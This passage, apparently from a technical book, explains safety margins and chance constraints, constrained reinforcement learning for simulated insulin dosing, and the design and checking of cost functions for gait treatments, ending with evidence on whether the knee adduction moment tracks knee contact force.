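The designer can prevent this with a *safety margin*, which means planning to stay some distance from the limit. A *chance constraint* determines the distance by requiring the limit to hold with a stated probability. Suppose the floor is 70 mg/dL and the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. For 95% safety at one moment, the predicted glucose must therefore be at least

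    70 + 1.645 × 12 = 89.7 mg/dL

However, a plan covers many moments. If the predicted glucose is 89.7 at twelve of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If all twelve errors were identical, it would be 5%. Glucose errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the actual chance is probably between these two figures.

To be 95% sure of all twelve moments without assuming independence, the designer can divide the remaining 5% risk equally among them, giving each 0.42%. This requires a margin of 2.64 standard deviations, so the plan must stay above about 102. With the same margin below a ceiling of 180, the plan must stay between 102 and 148, less than half of the original range. If the standard deviation were 21 instead of 12, the two margins would overlap and no plan would satisfy both. A more accurate model allows smaller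 margins, which give the controller more freedom.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) added a 10 mg/dL safety margin to a *shield* for simulated insulin dosing. A shield checks a trained policy's actions before the system carries them out. Their shield predicts glucose after each candidate dose and penalises any dose whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, to protect a clinical limit of 70. They prove that if the predictor has, for example, a 95% chance of never overestimating glucose by more than the margin during the prediction period, then a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at or above 70 throughout that period.

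The theorem concerns the worst error over the whole period, so it avoids the problem of the twelve moments, but someone still has to show that the predictor is that reliable. With a standard deviation of 12, a margin of 10 would give only 80% safety at a single moment. Kwon and colleagues trained a predictor with a typical error of about 4.4 over two hours, which makes a margin of 10 look much more adequate, but they measured that error on simulated patients.

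As implemented, the shield also gives less protection than the theorem guarantees. The policy is less likely to choose a dose that fails the shield's check, but it still can. The predictive check is off when glucose is between 60 and 80, on both sides of the limit it protects, because small amounts of noise near the floor made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. Below 60, a separate rule blocks insulin and requires carbohydrate.

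### Limits on an average

*Constrained reinforcement learning* usually limits an average. The policy must earn as much reward as possible while a separate tally of harm, averaged over *episodes* (complete runs of the task), stays within a budget d. This literature calls the tally "cost", though it is separate from the objective. A common method alternates two steps:

    policy:       maximise   average reward − λ × (average tally − d)
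    multiplier:   λ ← max(0, λ + step × (average tally − d))

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm sets automatically, raising it while the average exceeds the budget and lowering it when the average is below.

The earlier example shows this with a reward of −(u − 10)², a tally of u and a budget of 6. Starting from λ = 0 with a step of 1, the policy chooses u = 10, then 8, 7 and 6.5, while λ rises through 4, 6 and 7 towards 8. The policy's u converges to the budget but exceeds it at every step on the way. With a step of 4, λ alternates forever between 0 and 16, and u between 10 and 2. Those two values of u average 6, so a designer who looked only at the average over training would think the method was working.

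Training a real policy adds noise and delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing multiplier methods oscillate and often violate their limits, because they are sensitive to their settings and respond late. Its own method of adjusting the multiplier cut violations by 74% in the best case. A limit that must hold in every state is harder still to enforce, since each state needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to produce these multipliers. The usual update makes such a network oscillate severely, so the paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise it.

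Even when a multiplier converges, it controls only the average. Suppose an insulin policy may leave a patient with dangerously low blood glucose for an average of 15 minutes a day. The policy can meet that limit with two and a half hours on one night in ten and none on the other nine, which could be far more dangerous than 15 minutes every night.

When a limit applies only to the average tally, the best choice can be to exceed it in some episodes. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that has a reward of 90 and a tally of 12 with one that has a reward of 70 and a tally of 5. The budget is 8, so only the second policy is acceptable by itself. But an optimiser that may mix them can use the first in three out of seven episodes, which gives an average tally of 8 and raises the average reward to 78.6. If each policy's tally is the same in every episode,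 those three episodes each exceed the budget by half.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the tally over the worst ten, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. Across five standard algorithms and three tasks in which a simulated robot moves among hazards, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

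Most of those policies are poor evidence against average limits, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also broke the average limit. The ninth is clearer evidence because its average tally was 19, within the budget of 25, yet its worst ten episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for other algorithms.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter limit, including a multiplier driven by the worst recent episodes. On their main navigation task, none of the 17 policies they measured brought the worst episodes within budget, and the reward fell towards zero under the stronger penalties. In simulated running under a speed limit, however, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept a high reward. One was the ordinary multiplier method trained to a budget below the real one, which amounts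 to a safety margin on the average cost. That result comes from single training runs.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. They also point out that at least one method controlled the worst episodes in every running task, but none did in any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task may be responsible. Scarce data may also make control harder, since *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events leave a learner with little information about some actions.

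Designers can limit bad outcomes directly. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends the same for adverse events in treatment policies. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a bound. That probability doesn't depend on how far episodes exceed the bound, so the average of the worst episodes is the better measure when severity matters.

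Another option is to override unsafe actions as they arise. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared an override with a multiplier method on three simulated machines. By construction, the override allowed no violations of the hard limit. With the multiplier, the violation rate rose from 35% to 59% by the end of training for a quadrotor, and from 8% to 43% for a pendulum, where the spread between training runs was as large as the average. However, an override can only block actions it identifies as unsafe, and for a patient that identification depends on a model.

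Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained methods on one virtual patient from each group and tested them on nine others. Each method was meant to keep glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. On the training patients, seven met both targets on average, with 83–89% of the time in range, while the eighth reached only 37%. On the new patients none met both, and time in range for those seven fell to 74–78%. A model fitted to a patient should resemble that patient more closely than another virtual patient does, so performance should drop less, but a controller that stays within its limits on the model can still break them on the patient.

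The shield recovered some of the loss by adapting its predictions to each patient's records. Among simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the methods. In type 1 diabetes, the effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 8 points. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds and no prediction often made control worse. Large corrections for high glucose pushed glucose too low, the shield then recommended food, and glucose rose again.

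## Checking the problem statement before using its answer

A solver can converge even when the problem is badly stated. If a designer forgets a joint or mistypes an allowance, the solver can still return a movement that satisfies every constraint at a low cost. She therefore needs checks that can fail when the problem statement is wrong.

### A dry run without the treatment

Hammond and colleagues divide the work into three runs, each starting from the previous run's solution. *Tracking optimisation* looks for a movement that obeys the laws of motion and stays close to the measured joint angles, joint moments, ground forces and muscle activity. *Verification optimisation* leaves out the treatment and solves the problem the designer intends to use for it. *Design optimisation* adds the treatment and solves the problem again.

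A verification run tests the problem statement before its answer is used. In the stroke design, this run tracked the muscle signals from the first run and the movement of the upper body, but no longer tracked leg angles, joint moments or ground forces. If the muscle signals determine how the legs move, the model should walk as before. The solver should also finish quickly, because its first guess is already the best solution.

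If the model walks differently, the problem statement probably contains a mistake. Hammond and colleagues give three examples. The designer may have given a joint neither a controller nor a tracking term, so the solver can swing it without penalty. She may have given a joint both, so two terms act on it. Or she may have changed a joint's allowance, and therefore its weight, after the tracking run. In a treatment run, any of these mistakes could have effects that look like effects of the treatment.

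The dry run works like the control group in an experiment, as long as it includes everything except the treatment. When Salati and colleagues designed a new gait for the man with bad knees, they put the limits on his feet and trunk into the dry run before adding the knee term. If those limits had conflicted with his normal walk, the dry run would have revealed it.

A successful dry run is no evidence that the design term is right, because the dry run leaves that term out. It would succeed even if the designer later asked for 10% more energy use when she meant 10% less. It also tests the model only near the movement used to fit it, while the treatment is meant to change that movement. And it can't show whether the tracking terms are loose enough to permit the treatment, because they add no penalty in a run where nothing should change.

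### The stroke design

Hammond and colleagues' stroke design was for a 79-year-old man with weakness on his right side. He chose to walk at 0.5 m/s on a treadmill, and his fastest comfortable speed was 0.8 m/s. Hammond and colleagues wanted 0.8 m/s to become his usual speed because a pedestrian needs to walk about that fast to cross a typical street before the light changes.

Hammond and colleagues' design rests on the hypothesis that the brain produces the shared signals of the muscle synergies and the spinal cord sets the fixed proportions in which those signals drive the muscles. If so, a stroke should change the signals but not the proportions. They therefore fitted six synergies to each leg, with the same proportions in both legs, and compared the signals. In four of the six pairs, the two signals differed markedly in size. They treated the smaller signal in each pair as impaired and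 the larger one as compensation.

The table gives the average (root-mean-square) errors of the first two runs.

| Run | Compared with | Joint angles | Joint moments | Ground forces | Muscle activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | data from the man | 2.1° | 5.1 Nm | 25.3 N | 0.038 |
| Verification | tracking run | 0.1° | 0.1 Nm | 0.7 N | 0.01 |

The foot-contact model alone matched the ground forces to within 4.6 N, and the synergies alone matched the joint moments to within 2.2 Nm. The errors were larger in the tracking run, where one movement had to fit all the data. The dry run then reproduced that movement almost exactly, though it took 101 iterations, a third as many as the tracking run.

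The design run added three kinds of term. The first tracked enlarged versions of the four weak signals. The second penalised differences in size within each pair, and the solver could choose how much to scale the stronger signal. The third set a target rate of energy use equal to the model's estimate for the man's walk at 0.5 m/s, 10% below its estimate for 0.8 m/s. Other terms kept the two remaining pairs of signals and the upper-body torques close to the dry run.

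In the solution, the four pairs reached closely matching peaks and the rate of energy use fell by 9.9%. Because the target was 10%, that figure doesn't show how much energy the man could save.

### Sixty per cent faster

Hammond and colleagues fixed the stride duration at its value from the trial at 0.8 m/s, a speed the participant could already reach. The solver then found a way of walking at 0.8 m/s that uses energy at the rate estimated for 0.5 m/s. The simulation therefore did not predict the 60% increase in speed that they report.

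The prediction that he would then choose 0.8 m/s depends on an assumption that people choose their speed to achieve a particular metabolic rate. Hammond and colleagues cite research that supports this for healthy people and for people who have had a stroke. Their own estimates raise a doubt about it in this man. If his energy use per second at 0.8 m/s is 1, his energy use per metre is

    0.5 m/s, before treatment:    0.90 / 0.5 = 1.80
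    0.8 m/s, before treatment:    1.00 / 0.8 = 1.25
    0.8 m/s, after treatment:     0.90 / 0.8 = 1.13

Before any treatment, he chose to walk slowly, even though walking 60% faster would have taken 11% more energy per second and 31% less energy over the same distance. If metabolic rate explains that choice, he must be very sensitive to it. He may instead walk slowly because he feels unsteady, in which case saving energy would not make him walk faster. The energy figures are a model's estimates, so the real difference in energy use could be larger.

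An experimenter could test the assumption without any treatment by tilting the treadmill slightly uphill and letting the man choose his speed. If he keeps to a fixed metabolic rate, he should slow down until his energy use returns to its usual level.

### A different objective for the same man

Salati and colleagues used the same man's walking data in a tutorial published in March 2026, but gave the solver a different goal. They wanted both legs to push and brake equally. They measured pushing and braking by *impulse*, which is force added up over time, in newton seconds (N s).

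| | Right push | Right braking | Left push | Left braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.92 | 15.64 | 18.42 | 5.35 |
| After | 10.77 | 10.80 | 10.84 | 10.69 |

Their prescription uses electrical stimulation to bring each muscle signal to the average of the two legs, and has no energy target. Hammond and colleagues had enlarged only the weak signals in four pairs and let the solver choose the scaling of the strong ones. Both designs met their targets, so a clinician can't choose between them on that basis.

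Besides using a different objective, Salati and colleagues used an updated skeleton, refitted the muscles and the foot contact, and used five synergies per leg instead of six. Isolating the effect of the objective would require solving both problems on the same model. Scoring each solution on the other's objective would also help. If the energy-saving walk had nearly equal pushes, the choice of objective would matter less.

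The table can also be checked against basic physics. Over a repeating stride at constant speed, the pushing and braking impulses must cancel. Before treatment, pushing totals 24.34 N s and braking 20.99 N s. The difference of 3.35 N s would speed up an 80.5 kg man by about 0.04 m/s every stride. After treatment, the difference is only 0.12 N s. Part of the change in the table may therefore come from correcting a small inconsistency in the pre-treatment walk.

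### Testing the solution

A designer should report every cost term separately, because the total can hide a large error. A total of 6 could mean that six terms each equal 1, so every error is exactly at its allowance. It could also mean that five terms are zero and the sixth is 6, so one error is 2.4 times its allowance, which may be unacceptable.

The next step is to remove one term at a time and solve again. In the stroke design, the solver used the signal-matching and energy-saving terms together, so the result doesn't show that more equal signals caused the saving. If the saving remained after removing the signal terms, the solver could save energy without equalising the signals. The design run took about 12 hours of processor time, so removing each of the three kinds of term in turn would take about a day and a half. When two terms penalise nearly the same thing, removing only one may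 change little, so the designer should also try removing both.

She should also vary the design value. For the knee operation, Salati and colleagues tried corrections of 3, 6 and 9 degrees and interpolated to find the one that met the target. Three values are enough if the response is smooth, but they can miss a sudden change from one way of walking to another. For the stroke design, she could ask for energy savings of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. She would learn more from finding where the solver starts to miss the target, or where the walk becomes strange, than from one successful run at 10%.

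Restarting from other initial guesses tests whether the solver has missed a better solution. The NMSM Pipeline's methods follow the slope of the cost downhill and can stop at a solution that is only better than those nearby. Because each run starts from the previous solution, the search for a treatment begins at the patient's current walk. If restarts reach the same cost with clearly different movements, the cost does not determine the prescription, and the designer needs another reason to choose among the movements.

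The software also limits how far each angle, speed and control may go beyond its range in the initial guess. A solution that reaches one of these limits may reflect the initial guess more than the patient's needs, so she should widen the limit and solve again.

The solver checks the laws of motion only at selected moments. With 100 equal intervals in a stride of 1.5 seconds, those moments are 15 milliseconds apart, so an impact lasting 20 milliseconds would cover only one or two of them. Solving again on a finer time grid should leave the result almost unchanged. If the energy saving shrinks as the grid gets finer, some of it came from errors between the checked moments.

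### From one stride to several

The solver adjusts a whole stride at once, including its end, to satisfy the constraints, but a real walker has to continue from wherever the last step ended. The designer can imitate this with a forward simulation, setting the starting state, applying the controls and running the model for several strides without further optimisation. An error of 1 degree grows to 6.2 degrees after ten strides if each stride multiplies it by 1.2, and shrinks to 0.1 degrees if each stride multiplies it by 0.8. After a single stride the two errors are 1.2 and 0.8 degrees, which are easy to confuse.

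Williams and colleagues tested predictions for several strides of the same man, though the solver predicted each stride separately instead of running the controls forward. Their controller combined a stored pattern of muscle signals with feedback that corrected the signals using the joints' angles, velocities and moments. They set the stored pattern to between 0% and 125% of its normal size and fitted the feedback to make up the difference. They then used the solver to find a nearly repeating walk that started close to the measured position and speed.

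Only the controllers with the stored pattern at 75%, 100% or 125% succeeded. At 100%, the average error in knee angle was 4.9 degrees on the right and 6.0 on the left. With no stored pattern, the model could walk only after Williams and colleagues dropped the requirement on its starting state, and it then took short, wide steps, with knee errors of 19.7 and 15.4 degrees. Yet a designer choosing between these two controllers by closeness of fit would have picked the one with no stored pattern, because it had reproduced all ten muscle signals more closely during fitting.

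The test was easier than it may appear because Williams and colleagues fitted the controllers to the five strides that differed most from the average and tested them on the three most typical. They had also used all eight strides to fit the muscle properties, so the test strides were not completely new to the model.

They then removed the feedback. To their surprise, the full stored pattern alone succeeded on all three test strides. With the pattern at 75% and still no feedback, only one stride succeeded, and the knee hardly bent while the foot was on the ground. The success of the full pattern suggests that a single undisturbed stride from a nearly correct start hardly needs feedback. Such a test therefore can't show whether the feedback would keep the man upright over many strides or after a stumble.

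### Comparing the cost with a person's judgement

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed a check that needs no solver. The designer collects a few *trajectories*, which are records of a task from start to finish, and someone who knows the task ranks them. The designer then ranks them by cost or reward and looks for pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order.

The following invented example has four walks, with misses measured in allowances. The cost is the sum of the squared misses.

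| Walk | Energy miss | Asymmetry miss | Cost | Therapist's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, clearly improved | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Steady, slightly improved | 1.5 | 2 | 6.25 | 2 |
| Present walk | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Efficient, but the toes catch the ground | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

Four walks make six pairs. The cost ranks three pairs in the same order as the therapist and reverses the other three, all of which include the walk with the catching toes. The cost has no term for lifting the foot clear of the ground. If the designer adds one and this walk falls short of the required clearance by three times the allowance, its cost rises to 9.25 and all six pairs match the therapist's order. If she makes the allowance 50% larger, the same shortfall is only twice the allowance, the walk's cost is 4.25, and two pairs are still reversed. The check can therefore detect a term that is too weak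 as well as one that is missing.

A simple score for this is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total. It is 0 in the table and 1 after the stronger correction. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a similar measure, which compares a person's preferences among sets of trajectories with those that a reward implies. According to the paper, the result can mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

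Rankings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing. The order is sensible, but if the car crashes with probability p and otherwise arrives, its average reward is (1 − p) − 10p, which is above zero whenever p is below 1/11. An optimiser would therefore choose driving over staying parked even if the car crashed once in every 12 trips. The designer can calculate this break-even probability and compare it with the risk people would accept.

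*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes both tests in a list of eight checks and applies the list to rewards from 19 papers on autonomous driving. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, which cover rankings, risk and *reward shaping*.

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, on top of the reward for the outcome. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They advise designers to define the reward for outcomes separately from any shaping, and to report both totals.

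Tracking terms in a walking model resemble shaping, because they favour a particular way of walking. They are easier to justify here, since a patient's present walk is evidence of what he can do and a model may leave out his balance or his pain. Reporting them separately from the design terms still helps the designer see how much of the cost comes from missing the treatment goal and how much from departing from the present walk.

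### How people design rewards

Knox and colleagues also found that designers of driving rewards commonly work by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. This can remove obvious faults, but the reward may come to suit the learning algorithm and the situations used during tuning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger as misdesign through overfitting and invalid task specifications.

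Knox and colleagues treat trial-and-error reward design as a warning sign, but not proof, of a bad reward. They would let designers use observations to measure outcomes better or to adjust separately defined shaping. By that standard, a gait designer who sees the toes catch may add a term for foot clearance. She should be more careful about lowering the treatment target because the solver missed it, since the patient's needs have not changed.

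A designer can only correct faults that she has seen. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that people write rewards with certain situations in mind, and that these rewards may cause unwanted behaviour in new ones. They therefore treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she considered. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each situation, then combines these into a range of probable true rewards. Its user study compared this method with writing a single reward for all the situations.

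The choice of test situations also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for choosing the next situation for the designer to consider. In tests with simulated designers, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the most difficult ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward made the car crash. Real designers are less consistent than simulated ones, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. A gait designer could similarly solve her problem at a slower speed or on a gentle slope before asking the patient to learn the new walk.

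## A knee treatment in which the target measure and the real aim can diverge

A cost function can pass every computer check and still target the wrong quantity, because those checks don't measure anything inside the patient. Such measurements exist for the knee adduction moment, because a few people have artificial knees that record the force it is supposed to represent. Engineers have also minimised the moment in simulation, and patients have tried the resulting walk.

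### What the moment stands for

The knee adduction moment is roughly the upward force from the ground multiplied by the sideways distance between the line of that force and the centre of the knee. The man with osteoarthritis in Salati and colleagues' study weighs 72.8 kg, or 714 N. If the upward force equals his weight, a peak moment of 44.3 Nm means that the line passes 6.2 cm to the inner side of the knee's centre. At his target of 30.3 Nm, the distance would be 4.2 cm, so the treatment has to bring the knee and the line about 2 cm closer together.

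The moment matters because it is presumed to affect cartilage. The thigh bone rests on the shin bone at two places, on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and many researchers believe that too much force on the inner contact contributes to osteoarthritis there. *Decreased Knee Adduction Moment Does Not Guarantee Decreased Medial Contact Force* (Walter, D'Lima and colleagues, 2010) explains that only an implant with force sensors can measure that force directly. A gait laboratory can calculate the moment for anybody, using cameras and a force plate. Studies have also linked a high peak moment to more pain, more severe disease and faster progression.

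The two quantities are related in the same way as the loads on two supports under a plank:

    inner force = F/2 + M/d

Here F is the total force pressing the bones together, d is the distance between the two contacts, and M is the turning effect that the joint surfaces carry. Muscles and ligaments carry the rest of the adduction moment. If the contacts are 5 cm apart, lowering M by 10 Nm reduces the force on the inner side by 200 N.

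But F can change too, because much of it comes from muscles, which squeeze the joint when they contract. If a new way of walking makes them contract harder and raises F by 400 N, the inner force returns to its starting value. A model without muscles, like the one Salati and colleagues used for this man, can calculate the adduction moment but not F.

### A walk designed to lower the moment

The moment usually has two peaks in each step, one soon after the foot lands and one before it leaves the ground. Turning the toes outwards can lower the second peak, but the first is more strongly associated with progression of the disease. In *Design of patient-specific gait modifications for knee osteoarthritis rehabilitation*, Fregly, Reinbolt and colleagues (2007) looked for a way of walking that would lower both peaks in one patient.

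They fitted a full-body model to the patient and minimised the adduction moment while limiting how far the new walk could depart from the old one. According to Salati and colleagues, they also prescribed the motion of the feet and let the ground forces vary only slightly. The solver therefore had to lower the moment by moving the rest of the body over the feet rather than by placing the feet differently.

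The solution, medial thrust gait, brought the knee inwards by bending the leg slightly more, turning the pelvis slightly more, and tilting it slightly less from side to side. The model predicted that the first peak would fall by 32–54% and the second by 34–56%. After training, the patient achieved reductions of 39–50% and 37–55%. The patient's movements also changed as predicted, except that pelvic tilt stayed about the same.

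This was a good test of the model, and few designs are tested this well. However, Fregly and colleagues judged success by the moment, the same quantity they had minimised. Their result shows that the patient could lower the moment as predicted, but not whether the force on the inner side of the knee also fell.

### The same target in a later design

Salati and colleagues calculated the target for their own patient from the threshold of 2.5% of body weight times height:

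    0.025 × 714 N × 1.7 m = 30.3 Nm

His peaks of 44.3 Nm on the right and 43.15 Nm on the left therefore had to fall by 32% and 30%.

For the new gait, Salati and colleagues tried settings of 10, 15 and 20 Nm in the knee cost term and found that about 15 Nm met the target. They describe this setting both as the level above which the term penalises the moment and as the term's maximum allowable error. On either reading, the term was still adding to the cost at 30.3 Nm, about twice the setting. The other terms and the constraints kept the moment from falling further. If the designer loosened the limits on the trunk, for example, the same setting could give a lower moment but a less natural gait.

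For each of the three surgical corrections they tried, they changed the knee's sideways angle in the model and solved the dry-run problem again. The moment fell because the leg had a different shape. The cost had no term for the moment, so it did not reward lowering the moment further by changing the way the man walked, as the cost in the gait design had. The simulation is approximate, since a surgeon changes the angle of the shin bone below the knee, not the angle of the joint itself.

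The meta-analysis *Change in adduction moment following medial open wedge high tibial osteotomy* found that real operations lowered the knee adduction moment by about 40% and did not alter the moments that act to bend and straighten the knee. Such a treatment is less likely to increase the work of the muscles, so the adduction moment may be a better guide to the effect of surgery than to the effect of a new gait.

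The operation also doesn't require the patient to learn a new walk, which the other people in Salati and colleagues' pilot study could not do.

### Forces measured inside the knee

In *Knee Adduction Moment and Medial Contact Force*, Kutzner, Trepczynski and colleagues (2013) studied nine people whose artificial knees contained strain gauges and a transmitter. Each person walked barefoot six times at a comfortable speed while the implant recorded the contact forces and a gait laboratory measured the knee adduction moment.

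The table gives R², the share of the variation in inner force that a straight-line relationship with the moment accounts for. Stance is the time when the foot is on the ground.

| Part of stance | All nine people together | Range when each person has a separate line |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.56 | 0.09–0.90 |
| Early | 0.76 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Late | 0.51 | 0.25–0.91 |

The moment looks like a good proxy in early stance but a doubtful one in late stance. When the moment was 1% of body weight times height in late stance, the inner force could be anywhere from 58% to 174% of body weight, depending on the person. The inner force also had a higher average peak in late stance (187% of body weight) than in early stance (176%).

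The early-stance figures may overstate how well the moment tracks the force. They come from many instants within each step, and both the moment and the force rise as the leg takes the body's weight. That alone would produce a strong correlation, whether or not a treatment that lowers the moment also lowers the force. When Kutzner and colleagues compared the peak values of different people, the correlation was only moderate to poor. For the early peak, walking speed and leg alignment together gave an R² of 0.76, and adding the moment raised it only to 0.77. Nine people are too few to be sure, but the moment may have added little to what walking speed and leg alignment already predicted.

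The moment was better at predicting the share of the load on the inner side, with an R² of 0.75 over the whole of stance. This may be because, in the plank formula, M determines how unevenly the two contacts share the load, but the force on each also depends on F, which varies with muscle activity.

Even where the relationship is strong, the force changes by a smaller percentage than the moment. Kutzner and colleagues estimated that a 10% lower moment would go with a 4.6% lower force in early stance, with individual estimates from 3.6% to 5.5%. On those figures, a 32% cut in the moment would lower the force by about 12–18%. This assumes that the relationship holds when a person deliberately walks differently. Kutzner and colleagues could not test that assumption, because they studied only ordinary walking and each person's peak moment varied too little between trials.

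Walter and colleagues did test it, in an 83-year-old man with a force-measuring implant in his right knee. He walked five times in his usual way, five times with medial thrust and five times with hiking poles. For medial thrust, they told him to bring the knee towards the midline by bending it more and turning the hip inwards.

| Reduction from his usual walk | Medial thrust: moment | Medial thrust: inner force | Poles: moment | Poles: inner force |
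|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | 32% | 5%* | 33% | 5%* |
| Second peak | 15%* | 20% | 47% | 42% |
| Total over stance (impulse) | 38% | 12% | 44% | 28% |

*Not statistically significant.

At the first peak, medial thrust lowered the moment by 32%, almost exactly the reduction the man with osteoarthritis needed in his right knee. The force fell by 4.5%, well short of the 12–18% suggested by ordinary walking and too little to distinguish from no change.

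The likeliest explanation, according to Walter and colleagues, is the *knee flexion moment*, the turning effect that tends to bend the knee. Its first peak rose by 79% with medial thrust. When a person walks on a more bent knee, the muscles at the front of the thigh have to pull harder to stop it folding, and their pull presses the bones together. Fitting both peaks of all 15 trials, Walter and colleagues obtained

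    inner force = 0.38 × adduction moment + 0.13 × size of flexion moment + 0.50

By this equation, the benefit is cancelled if the flexion moment rises by about three times as much as the adduction moment falls. The equation's R² was 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the adduction moment alone. The evidence is weaker for the first peak alone, where including the flexion moment raised R² from 0.29 to only 0.54. The force at that peak hardly varied among the three gaits, so there was little variation to explain.

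The definition of the moment also affected the result. To calculate it, an engineer has to decide which direction counts as forwards for the shin. Turning that direction by 18 degrees raised R² for the first peak from 0.29 to 0.57, because it mixed some of the flexion moment into the calculated adduction moment. The second peak needed a turn of 4 degrees the other way. Two laboratories that choose different directions could therefore give the same optimiser different targets, both called the adduction moment.

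Medial thrust did reduce the load on this man's knee later in the step and over stance as a whole. Fregly, D'Lima and Colwell (2009), in *Effective gait patterns for offloading the medial compartment of the knee*, also measured a reduction in inner force over stance, of 16% with medial thrust and 27% with poles. They too studied one person with an implant, probably the same man, which would mean the two results are not independent. Kinney, Besier and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in In Vivo Knee Contact Forces through Gait Modification*, tested nine modified gaits in one person with an implant. Long poles placed wide apart lowered the inner force most, by up to 34%, but not in early stance.

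Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the man whom Walter and colleagues studied wore a shoe with a stiffer outer sole. The shoe lowered his first peak moment by 13%, and the reductions in the moment correlated with reductions in the force (R² = 0.67). A shoe doesn't require the wearer to bend the knee more. The moment was thus a fair proxy for the force with this treatment but a poor one with the other, at the same point in the same man's step.

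Walter and colleagues warn against generalising from him. He had an artificial joint and straight legs, whereas most people with osteoarthritis on the inner side of the knee have bowed legs.

### Medial thrust in patients with bowed legs

Bowd, Van Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *Altered gait strategies show inconsistent medial compartment unloading*, studied the patients for whom the treatment would matter most, testing 30 knees in 29 people with bowed legs who were waiting for an osteotomy. In a single visit, researchers demonstrated three altered gaits, let the patients practise and then recorded them walking.

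For medial thrust, the patient had to reduce the largest sideways angle of the knee during the first half of stance. Only 20 of the 30 knees met this condition. In the other ten, the angle increased by 2 degrees on average, even though the researchers watched and corrected the patients.

In the 20 successful knees, the estimated inner force in early stance rose from 1.59 to 1.67 times body weight, although the patients walked more slowly. The total force on the knee rose from 2.40 to 2.80 times body weight. If these peaks occur at the same instant, the plank formula separates two effects, in body weights:

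    usual walk:       1.59 = 1.20 (half the total) + 0.39 (uneven loading)
    medial thrust:    1.67 = 1.40 (half the total) + 0.27 (uneven loading)

The new walk shifted load towards the outer side, as intended. That took about 0.12 body weights off the inner side, but the higher total load added about 0.20. Bowd and colleagues also give 1.59 as the usual value for all 30 knees, so part of the rise could reflect a difference between the successful patients and the whole group.

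The other two gaits moved the load to a different part of the step or the knee. With the toes turned out, the inner force fell from 1.63 to 1.44 body weights late in stance but rose from 1.59 to 1.70 early on. Walking with the feet wider apart lowered the late inner force to 1.52 but raised the late outer force from 0.95 to 1.08. A cost function that penalised only the late inner peak would have scored both gaits as improvements.

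Bowd and colleagues estimated all of these forces, rather than measuring them, with a generic muscle model scaled to each patient's size and adjusted for the angle of the leg. The model divides the work among the muscles by minimising muscle activation and the energy of contact in the joint. This cost function is itself an assumption, and it may suit a practised walk better than an unfamiliar one. People learning a movement often tense opposing muscles together, which the model would tend to leave out, so the true rise in force may have been larger.

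The patients also had little chance to learn the walk, and Bowd and colleagues suggest that longer training might make it smoother and more effective. Nobody optimised the walk for individual patients. They all received the same demonstrations, whereas Fregly and colleagues designed a gait for one patient and then trained that patient to perform it. This difference could matter a great deal. Baniasad, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knee adduction moment decomposition* that the same instruction can lower the adduction moment in some patients and raise it in others.

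Bowd and colleagues judged success by the angle of the knee, not by the moment. Their result is evidence against prescribing medial thrust after a short lesson, but it does not show that the moment fell while the force rose. In the man with the implant, the moment fell a long way while the force fell slightly or moderately, and the proxy greatly overstated the benefit at the first peak. Neither case fully meets the definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy to improve while the true objective gets worse.

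### Testing the proxy on the changed walk

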